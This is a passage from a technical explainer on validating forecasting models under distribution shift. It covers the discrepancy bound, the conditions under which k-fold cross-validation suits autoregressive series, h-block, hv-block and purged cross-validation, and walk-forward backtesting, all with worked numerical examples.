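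The relation between features and target can also change, so that the same inputs call for a different forecast. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes how this happened to the French utility EDF. Its models forecast electricity demand from the calendar, the temperature and recent demand. Their average error was usually around 1%, but it was around 5% in the first weeks of the lockdown. The calendar and the weather were as usual, but daily demand on every day of the week had come to resemble that of a Saturday. For the model this is a change in the relation, because a Tuesday in March no longer had the demand that the training data would suggest, although in a plot of demand it looks like a drop in the mean.

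Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, distinguish conditional shift, in which the relation between the features and the outcome changes, from covariate shift, in which the relation stays the same but the features move to values that are rare in the training data. Covariate shift hurts flexible models with many features most, because they have little training data for those values. As an example of conditional shift in share prices, they cite evidence that the returns to a predictor decline once it becomes widely known. They also tested random forests, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, on 17 US industry portfolios. In several years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, a forest trained on the latest 64 months beat one trained on the whole history in at least half of the industries. Both forests used the same method,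 so including the older data made the predictions worse in those cases.

Conditional shift can change which model is best, and then averaging over old test data leads to the wrong choice. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) compares single predictors of US hourly wages since 1975. The best predictor was sex through 1982 and education from 1983 on. The paper selects a predictor by training on five years of data, testing on the next year, and averaging all such tests equally. With samples of 2,000 workers a year, this procedure did not switch to education until 1990. It never trains on future data, so the delay comes entirely from the weight on old tests.

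Giving recent data more weight does not always improve forecasts, though. Baranovski repeated the exercise with flight delays, where the departure hour is the best single predictor in 137 of 186 months and other characteristics lead only briefly. With at least 250 flights a month, equal weights did best, and relying on the latest month alone did worst. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) reports a similar problem with electricity demand. Forecasts made in spring 2020 for the following year carried the lockdown level of demand forward as if it were permanent, and stayed unrealistically low for much of that year.

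### The discrepancy

How much a change matters therefore depends on both the data and the models. In *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*, Kuznetsov and Mohri define a measure that accounts for both. Their measure extends one that *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) uses for independent draws.

For dependent data, let $R_t(f)$ be the expected loss of model $f$ on row $t$ given everything that came before it. Give the past rows weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that add up to 1. The discrepancy is

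$$\mathrm{disc}(q) = \sup_{f}\Big(R_{n+1}(f) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} q_t\,R_t(f)\Big),$$

the largest amount, over all candidate models, by which the risk at the next step exceeds the weighted average risk in the past. It is zero for i.i.d. data.

In the shifted-mean series, let the candidates be all constant predictions $c$ between 0 and 2. With equal weights, the gap for a candidate is

$$1+(2-c)^2 - \big[0.8(1+c^2) + 0.2(1+(2-c)^2)\big] = 3.2\,(1-c).$$

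The gap is largest at $c=0$, so the discrepancy is 3.2. For the deployed model, $c=0.4$, the gap is 1.92, the difference between 3.56 and 1.64. If the analyst instead puts all the weight on the last 20 observations, every gap is zero.

The discrepancy can also be zero for a nonstationary series. Suppose log prices follow a random walk, and each candidate predicts today's log price $P_t$ plus some constant $c$. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2+c^2$ every day, so each candidate's past risk equals its future risk. If the candidates instead predict a fraction $a$ of today's log price, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2+(1-a)^2P_t^2$, which changes with $P_t$, so the discrepancy is usually not zero. Kuznetsov and Mohri make the same point with a random walk on a ring of states. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to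 any event, does not depend on the candidates and can be large in both cases.

Their main bound applies to any series and any fixed weights, without assuming stationarity or mixing. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$R_{n+1}(f) \le \sum_{t=1}^{n} q_t\,\ell_t(f) + \mathrm{disc}(q) + 2\alpha + M\,\lVert q\rVert_2\sqrt{2\log\frac{N(\alpha)}{\delta}}.$$

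Here $\ell_t(f)$ is the loss of $f$ on row $t$, and $\lVert q\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. $N(\alpha)$ is roughly the number of models needed to approximate every candidate's losses to within $\alpha$. Because the bound covers all candidates at once, it also holds for a model chosen after looking at the data. It caps the next step's expected loss, starting from the weighted loss on the sample, not from a k-fold score.

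The last term shrinks as the weights spread over more observations. The discrepancy need not shrink at all, even with unlimited data. In the example, concentrating the weights on the last 20 observations removes a discrepancy of 3.2 but raises $\lVert q\rVert_2$ from 0.10 to 0.22, which slightly more than doubles the noise term. (Squared errors with normal noise would need a cap to satisfy the condition on $M$.)

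### The part that data cannot supply

An analyst can't compute the discrepancy, because it involves the risk at step $n+1$, which nobody has observed. Kuznetsov and Mohri split it into two parts by inserting the average risk over the last $s$ observations:

$$\mathrm{disc}(q) \le \sup_f\Big(\frac1s\sum_{t=n-s+1}^{n} R_t(f) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} q_t R_t(f)\Big) + \sup_f\Big(R_{n+1}(f) - \frac1s\sum_{t=n-s+1}^{n} R_t(f)\Big).$$

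The first part compares the recent past with the whole past. An analyst can estimate it by replacing risks with observed losses and searching for the candidate with the largest gap. The first part is 3.2 in the example with $s=20$ and equal weights. The second part compares the future with the recent past, and the analyst has to assume it is small.

One such assumption is that the distribution changes by at most $\gamma$ in total variation distance at each step. The second part is then at most $\frac{s+1}{2}M\gamma$. With $s=20$, $M=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the bound is about 0.11. A larger $s$ gives a less noisy estimate of the first part but a weaker bound on the second.

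Some assumption like this is unavoidable. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a lower bound by Barve and Long for classifying independent, drifting observations into two categories. The error that no method can avoid grows like $(d\gamma)^{1/3}$, where $d$ measures the richness of the candidate set and $\gamma$ limits how much the distribution can change at each step. With $d=10$ and $\gamma=0.001$, that is about 0.2, up to a constant factor. *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015) is more cautious about estimating this kind of discrepancy, which it says takes significant further restrictions on the process.

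The data can be used to choose $s$. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) estimate a model's error over a rolling window whose length adapts to the data. To compare two models, they average the difference in losses over the last $\ell$ periods, for every possible $\ell$, and compare each average with those from all shorter windows. They treat any disagreement beyond sampling noise as error from stale data, then use the window with the smallest sum of this error and the noise. Capponi and colleagues build on this method.

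This works well when the recent past resembles the next step. It can't detect a change that hasn't happened yet, and Capponi and colleagues' guarantee still depends on the distance between recent distributions and the next one. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) also don't need to know the size of the drift in advance, but they target only the distribution at the last observed step.

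### Regimes absent from the sample

Suppose two series share all 100 observations of the example, but the next observation has mean 2 in one and mean 4 in the other. The deployed model predicts 0.4 in both. Its expected squared error is 3.56 in the first series and $1+3.6^2 = 13.96$ in the second. Any error estimate that depends only on the 100 observations is the same for both series, so it must be wrong by at least 5.20, half the difference, for one of them. This applies to shuffled folds, contiguous folds, a walk-forward backtest and any weighting of their results. More folds or repeated shuffles don't help, since they only reuse the same 100 observations.

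Li uses a similar argument for gaps inside the sample. Suppose the tests leave out a share $u$ of the sample, and the risk there could be higher by $\Delta$ without affecting any recorded test loss. Then any estimate of the whole sample's average risk based only on those losses is wrong by at least $u\Delta/2$ in the worst case. K-fold leaves no such gaps because it tests on every row, so it covers every regime in the sample, while a hold-out covers only the last stretch. Li's example is parameters tuned on a hold-out from late in a bull market, which fail in the bear market that follows.

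A better learning method can't fully make up for missing data either. Capponi and colleagues consider all cases in which every training distribution lies within total variation distance $V$ of the current one. They prove that, for any method, a bound on prediction error that holds in all these cases must include a term of order $V$, even if the analyst has chosen the right class of models.

Information about a new regime therefore has to come from outside the series. Italy locked down about a week before France, so Obst and colleagues used the change in Italian demand to adjust the French model, aiming for satisfactory forecasts from the first day of the French lockdown. No split of the French data from before the lockdown could have provided this information. Their approach assumed that the two countries would respond similarly to a stay-at-home order.

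## When is cross-validation still valid for a time series?

No error estimate can account for a regime that is absent from the sample. But some series stay in one regime, or come close to it after a simple transformation. K-fold is worth keeping for these series, especially short ones, because it tests on every row and trains each model on most of them. A walk-forward backtest on 60 monthly values has to make its first forecasts from very little data.

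Burman and Nolan (1992), in *Data-Dependent Estimation of Prediction Functions*, argued that cross-validation needs no alteration when the observations have a martingale-like structure, which roughly means that the errors of the best forecast have mean zero whatever came before them. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, restated the argument for the tables of lagged values used to train machine-learning models, with conditions that an analyst can partly check.

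### The autoregressive argument

The argument for k-fold concerns a purely autoregressive model, which forecasts the next value of a series from only its last $p$ values. Let $x_t$ be the $p$ values before $y_t$, and write $y_t = \mu(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$, where $\mu$ is the conditional mean and $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise, as before.

1. If the series is stationary, every row has the same joint distribution of features and target, and so will the first row after the sample ends. A test row from the middle of the series poses the same problem as a future one.
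2. If the model is purely autoregressive, its forecast for a row depends only on that row's $p$ lagged values and on the fitted function. Predicting a held-out value in the middle from its own past is then the same task as predicting the next value at the end.
3. If the $p$ lags contain everything in the past that helps the forecast, the errors $\varepsilon_t$ are uncorrelated with one another. The errors in the training rows then don't help to predict the error in the test row.
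4. The cross term between prediction and noise therefore drops out, at least approximately. The expected k-fold score is $\sigma^2$ plus the model's squared estimation error, and the expected squared error of the next forecast has the same form.

Under these conditions k-fold estimates the deployment error, apart from the usual shortfall in training data.

Step 3 doesn't require the analyst to know the right number of lags. A model with ten lags can represent a process that needs only three, and Bergmeir and colleagues point out that this is very common with machine-learning models. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, randomly chosen folds are fine for purely autoregressive models, especially those that overfit. Too few lags are a problem because they can leave the errors correlated. If each value equals the previous one, minus 0.3 times the one before that, plus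 independent noise, a model with only one lag leaves consecutive errors with a correlation of 0.23.

Cross-validation works here even though neighbouring rows share values. The number the model has to predict in Tuesday's row is a feature in Wednesday's row, which may well be in the training set. But an ordinary learning algorithm fits a function from features to targets and doesn't search the features of other rows for the answer. Li describes this as a case where the rows depend on each other but the algorithm can exploit little of that dependence.

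The conditions rule out both of the earlier examples of false skill. The model that drew a straight line between neighbouring prices used the date instead of lagged values, so step 2 fails. In the experiment with 20-day returns, step 3 fails for a reason that affects multi-step forecasts in general. If $y_t = \rho y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ with independent errors, even the best two-step forecast misses $y_{t+2}$ by $\varepsilon_{t+2} + \rho\varepsilon_{t+1}$, and the next day's forecast misses by $\varepsilon_{t+3} + \rho\varepsilon_{t+2}$. Both forecast errors contain $\varepsilon_{t+2}$, so their correlation is $\rho/(1+\rho^2)$, or 0.4 when $\rho = 0.5$, and adding lags to the model can't remove it.

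Some forecasting models, such as recurrent neural networks and exponential smoothing, which updates a running average as each value arrives, carry an internal state along the series instead of predicting from a table of lags. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a guide to common errors in testing forecasts, such models usually can't handle randomly missing values, so a walk-forward backtest is the only feasible way to test them.

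An analyst can sometimes make a series stationary. If it has a fixed trend or seasonal pattern, the analyst can model that part separately and use k-fold on the remainder. Taking differences is enough to make a textbook random walk stationary. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that no single transformation works for every series.

### The simulation

Bergmeir and colleagues also tested their argument on artificial data. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, describe the design and repeat it. There are three processes, all stationary:

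- an autoregression on three lags;
- a moving-average process, in which each value is a fresh shock plus a multiple of the previous shock;
- a seasonal autoregression fitted to monthly counts of accidental deaths in the United States.

For each process, Bergmeir and colleagues generated 1,000 series of 200 values. K-fold gave consistently more accurate error estimates than holding out the last part of the series, as long as the model was correctly specified. It also compared favourably with a variant that deletes training rows close to the test rows.

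No finite number of lags captures a moving-average process exactly, so the second case is a mild test of step 3. If each value includes $\theta$ times the previous shock, the best forecast gives the value $j$ steps back a weight of size $|\theta|^j$. In their rerun, Cerqueira and colleagues used models with five lags and drew values of $\theta$ with a typical size of about 0.33, which makes the first omitted weight about 0.001. In rare extreme draws, $\theta$ is close to 0.91 and that weight is 0.56. Most of the models were therefore close to correctly specified, as the theory requires.

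The rerun confirmed that k-fold generally beats a single hold-out in all three cases. Cerqueira and colleagues argue, however, that the comparison favours k-fold because it averages over many test sets, while the hold-out has only one. A rough calculation supports this. In their set-up, each series supplies 140 values for the error estimate, and the hold-out tests on the last 42. If the errors are normal with variance 1, an average of 42 independent squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.12 for an average of 140. Much of k-fold's advantage may therefore come from having more test points. The simulation shows that any leakage in k-fold was too small to cancel that advantage under these conditions, but it does not show that k-fold would beat a backtest with several test periods.

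### Testing the residuals

The condition on the errors is the easiest to check. Each row has one out-of-fold residual, the difference between its actual value and the prediction of the model trained without it. The analyst puts these residuals back in time order and tests them for autocorrelation. The usual tool is the Ljung-Box test, which combines the estimated autocorrelations $r_1, \dots, r_m$ of $n$ residuals into

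$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

If the residuals are independent, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, so a large value is evidence of correlation. A function in the R package *forecast* automates the procedure, with ten folds and 24 lags by default. In the function's manual page, *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman advise against using the k-fold errors at all if the test is significant, because the errors can then be too low. Correlated residuals mean that the past contains information the model hasn't used, so the remedy is usually a better model, for example one with more lags.

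A nonsignificant result is weaker evidence than a significant one, because the test can miss real autocorrelation. Suppose the test covers 24 lags, and 200 residuals have a true autocorrelation of 0.2 at lag 1 and none at longer lags. The true correlation adds about 8 to $Q$ and sampling noise adds about 24, for a typical total of 32. The 5% threshold is 36.4, so the test will miss this correlation more often than not. With only lag 1, the threshold is 3.8 and the test will usually detect the same correlation, so it is sensible to run the test at a few short lags too.

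The test also detects only linear correlation, so daily returns with volatility clustering can pass it. Their errors are uncorrelated but not independent, which weakens the argument for k-fold.

### What remains when the errors are uncorrelated

Lusompa argues that the cross term doesn't vanish exactly even if the errors form a martingale difference sequence, which means that each error has mean zero given all earlier ones. That is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, though weaker than being independent with mean zero. The counterexample is the simplest autoregression, $y_t = \rho y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ with $|\rho|<1$ and $\rho \neq 0$, where the analyst fits exactly the right model. With row $i$ left out, least squares estimates the slope as

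$$\tilde\beta_{-i} = \frac{\sum_{j\ne i} y_{j-1}y_j}{\sum_{j\ne i} y_{j-1}^2},$$

and the prediction is $y_{i-1}\tilde\beta_{-i}$. Its expected product with $\varepsilon_i$ is generally not zero, because the sums include later values of the series, and those depend on $\varepsilon_i$.

A small example shows how this happens. Let $\rho = 0.5$, let each error be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and start from $y_0 = 1$. The three rows have targets $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, each predicted from the value before it. Leaving out the middle row gives a slope of $(y_0y_1 + y_2y_3)/(y_0^2+y_2^2)$. The table lists the four possible histories up to $y_2$, averaging over the last error.

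| $\varepsilon_1$ | $\varepsilon_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Slope | Prediction of $y_2$ | Prediction × $\varepsilon_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.12 | +1.12 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.50 | −0.25 | 1.44 | 2.16 | −2.16 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.50 | 0.75 | −0.14 | 0.07 | +0.07 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.50 | −1.25 | 0.11 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The last column averages −0.23. The prediction correlates with the noise in the value it is predicting, even though the errors are independent and the model is the true one. This happens because $y_2$ is both the held-out target and the feature of the third row, and least squares gives more weight to rows with larger features. In the first history $y_2$ is 1.75, so the third row gets a large weight and pulls the slope towards 0.5. In the second history $y_2$ is −0.25, so the third row gets little weight and the slope stays close to the 1.5 that the first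 row alone would give.

The cross term enters the expected score with a factor of −2, so here it adds 0.46 to the score of the middle row, and cross-validation overestimates the error. Positively correlated errors typically have the opposite effect. Lusompa gives no general sign or size for the bias, but shows that it can differ between candidate models and so change which one cross-validation selects.

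To see how large it is in a longer sample, write the product of prediction and noise as

$$y_{i-1}\varepsilon_i\Big(\rho + \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} y_{j-1}\varepsilon_j}{\sum_{j\neq i} y_{j-1}^2}\Big).$$

The $\rho$ part has mean zero. The rest would too if the denominator were constant, because each product $y_{i-1}\varepsilon_i\,y_{j-1}\varepsilon_j$ contains two errors from different dates, and the later one has mean zero given everything earlier. The cross term can therefore differ from zero only because the denominator varies randomly, and in a long sample that variation is a small fraction of the denominator's size. For a series with short memory and errors that aren't too extreme, the cross term is then at most of order $1/n^2$, whereas the squared error from estimating the slope is of order $1/n$. If the errors are correlated, the products of neighbouring errors no longer average to zero,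 and the cross term can rise to order $1/n$, the same order as the squared estimation error.

The two positions are compatible. Bergmeir and colleagues treat the expected k-fold score as approximately the noise variance plus the model's squared error, and the approximation should be good for a small autoregression with enough lags and a few hundred observations. Lusompa shows that the equality is not exact, but also notes that the bias disappears as the sample grows. With three lags and 200 observations, the bias is unlikely to matter much. It could matter with a few dozen observations, or for models with many parameters per observation, where the expansion above does not guarantee that the bias is small.

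The bias is exactly zero for the last row of the sample, because all of its training rows come earlier. For the other rows, it would be zero if the errors had mean zero given the features of every row, including later ones. Lagged values break this condition, because today's error is part of tomorrow's feature. For analysts worried about the bias in small samples, Lusompa suggests block methods, which leave a gap between the training and test rows. These methods are also the main remedy for correlated errors.

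### Contiguous folds and deleted neighbours

With contiguous folds, only the rows near the edges of a test block have close neighbours in the training set, and no training data has to be discarded. The 152 rows with overlapping labels were 5% of the sample in the pure-noise experiment, but they would be 15% of a sample of 1,000. Ten folds on the same 1,000 rows would have 18 edges and 342 affected rows, about a third of the sample. Contiguous folds therefore work best when they are few and long compared with the label horizon.

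An analyst can also delete the training rows near each test row, but with shuffled folds this removes most of the training data. Suppose an analyst runs shuffled 5-fold cross-validation on 1,000 rows and deletes every training row within five steps of a test row. A training row then remains only if all ten of its neighbours are outside the test fold, and each is outside with a probability of about 0.8. That leaves about $800 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 86$ training rows. A 20-day label calls for deleting 19 steps on each side, which leaves practically none. Cerqueira and colleagues mention underfitting as a risk of this approach.

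Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation in 1994. It tests on one observation at a time and leaves the $h$ observations on either side out of the training set, which therefore has $n - 2h - 1$ rows. Here $h$ is the width of the gap, not the forecast horizon. *Comparison of Two Bandwidth Selectors with Dependent Errors* had already described a similar method for kernel smoothers, which leaves out $2l+1$ observations at a time. Li's experiment, which removed more and more neighbours of each test row, was h-block cross-validation with a growing $h$.

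Like leave-one-out, h-block cross-validation requires fitting one model per observation. Racine (1997), in *Feasible Cross-Validatory Model Selection for General Stationary Processes*, found a formula that greatly reduces the computation for least-squares models. Neural networks have no such shortcut, so a series of a thousand observations would require a thousand training runs, which may be infeasible.

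Cross-validation can also be unreliable for choosing between models. A selection method is consistent if the probability that it picks the model with the best predictive ability approaches 1 as the sample grows. Shao showed in 1993 that leave-one-out is not consistent. Suppose the choice is between the correct linear regression and one with an extra, useless feature. Leave-one-out selects the larger model whenever the extra feature reduces the sum of squared residuals by more than about twice the noise variance. This happens by chance about 16% of the time, however large the sample. Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, showed that h-block is also inconsistent. With a fixed $h$, it too trains on almost the whole sample and tests on a single point.

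The same paper introduced hv-block cross-validation, which tests on a block of $2v+1$ consecutive observations and deletes $h$ more on each side from the training set. Setting $v = 0$ gives h-block, and setting both to zero gives leave-one-out. Racine presented the method as consistent for stationary series in general. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (2019) corrects this. Racine's argument relied on the test blocks forming a balanced incomplete block design, in which every observation appears in the same number of test sets and every pair of observations appears together equally often. Test blocks of consecutive observations don't have this property. If each block has 101 observations, two adjacent days in the middle of the sample appear together in 100 blocks, two days that are 100 steps apart appear together in one, and two days further apart never do. The consistency of hv-block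 is therefore an open question again, though this doesn't show that the method chooses models badly.

Consistency and a good estimate of the deployment error can call for opposite splits. In Shao's result for independent data, the training set must grow with the sample but become a vanishing share of it, so almost all of a large sample goes to testing. With 1,000 observations, this might mean training on 100, and the score is then close to the error of a model trained on that few. That can be a poor guide to the error of the model the analyst will deploy.

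Large-sample theory doesn't settle the choice between these methods. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, note that existing large-sample results support both generic schemes such as k-fold and specialised ones such as h-block and hv-block. An analyst with a few hundred observations has to weigh leakage against lost training data for the case at hand. Another option is to keep all the training rows and add a term to the k-fold score that corrects for the correlation, as Rabinowicz and Rosset do. This substantially improved model evaluation in their numerical tests.

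### Purging and the embargo

In finance, the most obvious source of dependence is often the label itself, and the analyst knows exactly how far that dependence extends. Marcos López de Prado, a quantitative finance researcher, developed a version of k-fold for this case. It purges training rows whose labels overlap in time with those in the test block, and adds an embargo that drops the training rows immediately after the block.

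Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labelled rows, one per day, split into five contiguous folds. Each label is the return over the next 20 days, and the embargo is 10 days. If the middle fold, days 401 to 600, is the test block, ordinary contiguous k-fold would train on the other 800 rows.

1. The test labels cover the returns from day 402 (the first return in the label of day 401) to day 620 (the last return in the label of day 600).
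2. Before the block, the label of day 381 covers days 382 to 401 and does not overlap. The labels of days 382 to 400 do.
3. After the block, the label of day 601 covers days 602 to 621 and overlaps, as do all the others up to day 619. The label of day 620 starts on day 621 and is clear.
4. Purging therefore has to delete 19 rows on each side. Li uses a slightly wider rule that deletes a full horizon of 20, days 381 to 400 and days 601 to 620.
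5. The embargo deletes days 621 to 630.

That leaves days 1 to 380 and 631 to 1,000, or 750 rows. The first block has no training data before it and the last has none after it, so the training sets for those folds have 770 and 780 rows. The training sets average 760 rows over all five folds, only 5% less than without gaps.

The embargo applies only after the test block because features are computed from past data. Day 621's label doesn't overlap any test label, but its features might be the returns of days 617 to 621, four of which are also part of day 600's label. A training row just before the block doesn't have this problem, because its features end before the block begins and an analyst forecasting on day 401 would have known them all. A ten-day embargo is long enough for features with five lags, but not for the slow moving averages in Li's experiment, whose half-lives ran up to 40 days.

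Li treats both operations as the same tradeoff, in which the analyst gives up training rows to put distance between the training and test data. If the dependence beyond the label overlap fades as $e^{-d/5}$ and the loss never exceeds 1, the leakage bound for an embargo of 10 days is $2e^{-2} \approx 0.27$. Long label horizons remove many training rows because the horizon counts on both sides of the test block. With 100-day labels and the same embargo, the middle fold would lose 210 of its 800 training rows. If the horizon is close to the length of a fold, the analyst must choose between deleting most of the training data near the test block and accepting the leak.

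### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Purged k-fold tests each day once and gives one sequence of out-of-fold results. López de Prado's combinatorial version gives several. The analyst divides the series into $N$ consecutive groups, holds out every possible choice of $k$ of them in turn, and trains on the rest after purging and an embargo around each held-out group. With $N = 6$ and $k = 2$ there are

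$$\binom{6}{2} = 15$$

splits. Each split produces test results for two groups, so there are 30 group results in total, five for each group. The analyst can join these into five backtest paths, each of which contains one result for every group and so runs through the whole history. One path, for example, takes groups 1 and 2 from the split that holds out both of them, group 3 from the split that holds out 1 and 3, group 4 from the split with 1 and 4, and so on. Each path has its own average loss or trading profit, which gives the analyst five numbers to compare instead of one.

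The extra paths leave less training data for each model. Each model trains on four of the six groups, about 667 of 1,000 rows. If the two test groups are both in the interior and not adjacent, the gaps in the example above remove another 100. The model then has about 567 training rows instead of 750, and its error is likely to be further above that of a model trained on the full sample. The analyst also has to train 15 models instead of five.

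The five paths all cover the same days with the same actual returns, and only the models that made the forecasts differ. The spread between paths therefore mainly measures how much the result depends on the training data. It can't show how the method would have done if the market had behaved differently. Because the paths aren't independent, five similar results are much weaker evidence than five separate samples would be.

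In most of the tests, the model also trains on later data. Group 6 is the latest, so its five tests use only past data for training. Group 5 has only earlier training data in the one split that also holds out group 6. Every other test has at least one later group in its training set. So only 6 of the 30 group results come from a model that an analyst could have trained at the time, apart from the gap.

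### Why a gap cannot repair drift

Leaving a gap between the training and test data reduces leakage because dependence between observations usually fades with distance. It fades slowly for some series, such as the size of daily market moves. For such a series, a gap of a hundred days on each side of a 200-day test block would remove a quarter of the training data without eliminating the dependence. In principle, though, a longer series allows a wider gap, which reduces leakage further.

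Drift doesn't fade in this way. Suppose the observations are independent with noise variance 1, and their mean rises by 0.04 a day. A forecaster predicts each value by averaging the 50 training observations nearest to it in time. Under h-block cross-validation, these are the 25 closest remaining observations on each side. The higher values after the test day balance the lower ones before it, so the average has the right mean. The expected squared error is 1 from the noise in the test observation plus $1/50$ from the noise in the average, or 1.02, whether the gap is zero or 100 days.

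When the forecaster predicts the next value, all 50 observations are in the past, 25.5 days back on average. The prediction is too low by $25.5 \times 0.04 = 1.02$, and the expected squared error is $1 + 0.02 + 1.02^2 \approx 2.06$, twice the cross-validation estimate. The estimate is too low because the model could train on data from both sides of the test day, which it can still do with a wider gap.

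If the analyst knows that the mean follows a straight line, they can fit and remove the trend, and k-fold becomes reasonable. Without such knowledge, Li concludes that only walk-forward schemes can fully account for nonstationarity. A purged k-fold score indicates whether a kind of model could have fitted a period, given data from before and after it, while a walk-forward backtest estimates how well someone would have forecast that period with the data available at the time.

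## How is a walk-forward backtest run on a learned forecaster?

In a walk-forward backtest, every forecast error comes from a model that someone could have used at the time. The analyst must still choose how much history to train on, how often to refit the model and how to average the errors. These choices can change the backtest's result considerably.

### The procedure

Let $H$ be the horizon, so that the label of row $s$ is complete on day $s+H$.

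1. Choose the horizon, the first origin and the step $m$, which is the number of days between one fit and the next.
2. At origin $t$, collect the training rows whose labels have already arrived. Row $s$ qualifies if $s+H\le t$.
3. Tune the model on these rows alone, by choosing settings such as the number of lags or the learning rate of a neural network.
4. Fit the model to the same rows with the chosen settings.
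5. Forecast from days $t, t+1, \dots, t+m-1$. The model receives each day's new values as features, but its parameters stay fixed.
6. Score each forecast against the value that followed.
7. Move the origin forward by $m$ days and return to step 2, until no complete labels remain.
8. Average the losses, and keep the separate results for each fit.

If the fits take place on days $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_J$ and there are $N$ forecasts in total, the estimate is

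$$\hat R_{\mathrm{wf}} = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{J}\;\sum_{t=\tau_j}^{\tau_j+m-1}\ell\big(\hat f_{\tau_j}(x_t),\,y_{t+H}\big),$$

where $\hat f_{\tau_j}$ is the model fitted on day $\tau_j$ and the last block may be shorter than the others.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 days of data and trains a forecaster on five lags to predict a label that covers the next 20 days. The backtest starts at day 500, and the analyst refits the model every 50 days. On day 500, the last row with a complete label is row 480, so the first model trains on rows 5 to 480 and makes forecasts on days 500 to 549. The tenth and last model trains on rows 5 to 930 and makes forecasts on days 950 to 980. The ten models make 481 forecasts in total. The model deployed on day 1,000 is an eleventh, trained on rows 5 to 980, and the backtest includes none of its forecasts. A backtest therefore evaluates a procedure for producing models,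 and its result applies to the deployed model only if the analyst produces that model in the same way.

The condition in step 2 is easy to break by accident. A programmer who simply cuts the table at day 500 also trains on rows 481 to 499, whose labels contain returns from the test period. An embargo is unnecessary because all the training data come before the test block.

Forecasting researchers call this procedure rolling-origin evaluation, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* names Armstrong and Grohman (1972) among the first to describe it. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, reviewed the choices it involves, including fixed or rolling origins and fixed or rolling windows. In 1984, the statistician Philip Dawid arrived at a similar idea from the theory of inference. His "prequential" approach, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential", judges a statistical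 model by its successive forecasts, each made from the data before it. In trading, the procedure became known as walk-forward analysis through Robert Pardo's 1992 book *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems*. Pardo's version optimises a strategy's parameters on one stretch of data, tests them on the next, moves both stretches forward, and judges the strategy on the combined test results.

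### What the separate results show

Suppose an analyst runs a backtest with origins at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the shifted-mean series, whose mean moves from 0 to 2 after observation 80. At each origin, the analyst fits a model that predicts the average of its training data, then tests it on the next ten observations. The expanding window trains on everything up to the origin, and the rolling window trains on the latest 20 observations. As before, the expected squared errors leave out the noise in the training average.

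| Origin | Test block | Expanding window | Rolling window of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51–60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 61–70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 71–80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 81–90 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 90 | 91–100 | 4.16 | 2.00 |
| Average | | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| Deployment error | after 100 | 3.56 | 1.00 |

At origin 90, the expanding window holds 80 early observations and 10 late ones, so it predicts 0.22 and its error is $1+1.78^2=4.16$. The rolling window holds 10 of each, predicts 1, and has an error of 2.

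The averages are poor estimates of the deployment error. The expanding window's average is 1.13 too low and the rolling window's is 1.00 too high. The averages rank the two windows correctly, but they differ by only 0.43, while the deployment errors differ by 2.56.

The separate block results are more informative than the average. Both models did equally well until observation 80 and equally badly just after it, but the rolling window then recovered much faster. The expanding window's error on the last block is closer to its deployment error than its average error is, while the rolling window's last-block and average errors are equal. Both last-block errors are still higher than the deployment errors, because the deployed models train on ten more late observations. In a real sample these numbers would be noisy. The average of ten squared errors from a correct forecast has a standard deviation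 of about 0.45 here, so a jump from 1 to 5 stands out but a change from 1.0 to 1.4 does not.

It also helps to record the average signed error (actual value minus forecast). For the expanding window, it is 2.00 and 1.78 in the last two blocks, which suggests that the forecasts are too low and that newer training data would help. If only the noise variance rises, as in the earlier example where it goes from 1 to 4, both windows score 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, the signed errors stay near zero, and a shorter window would not improve the forecasts.

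The average also depends on the first origin. Starting at origin 10 instead of 50 adds four easy blocks to the expanding window's average, which falls to 1.80. Starting at origin 80 gives 4.58. An early start provides more test data, but the first models train on very little. A late start may leave only one regime to test on.

### Expanding or rolling window

An expanding window reduces the noise in the fitted model by using more data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends it for short series, and mentions a compromise that starts with an expanding window and switches to a rolling one once there is enough history. The choice makes little difference for methods such as exponential smoothing, which give the distant past almost no weight. It matters more for a machine-learning model on lagged values, which gives a row from ten years ago the same weight as one from last week.

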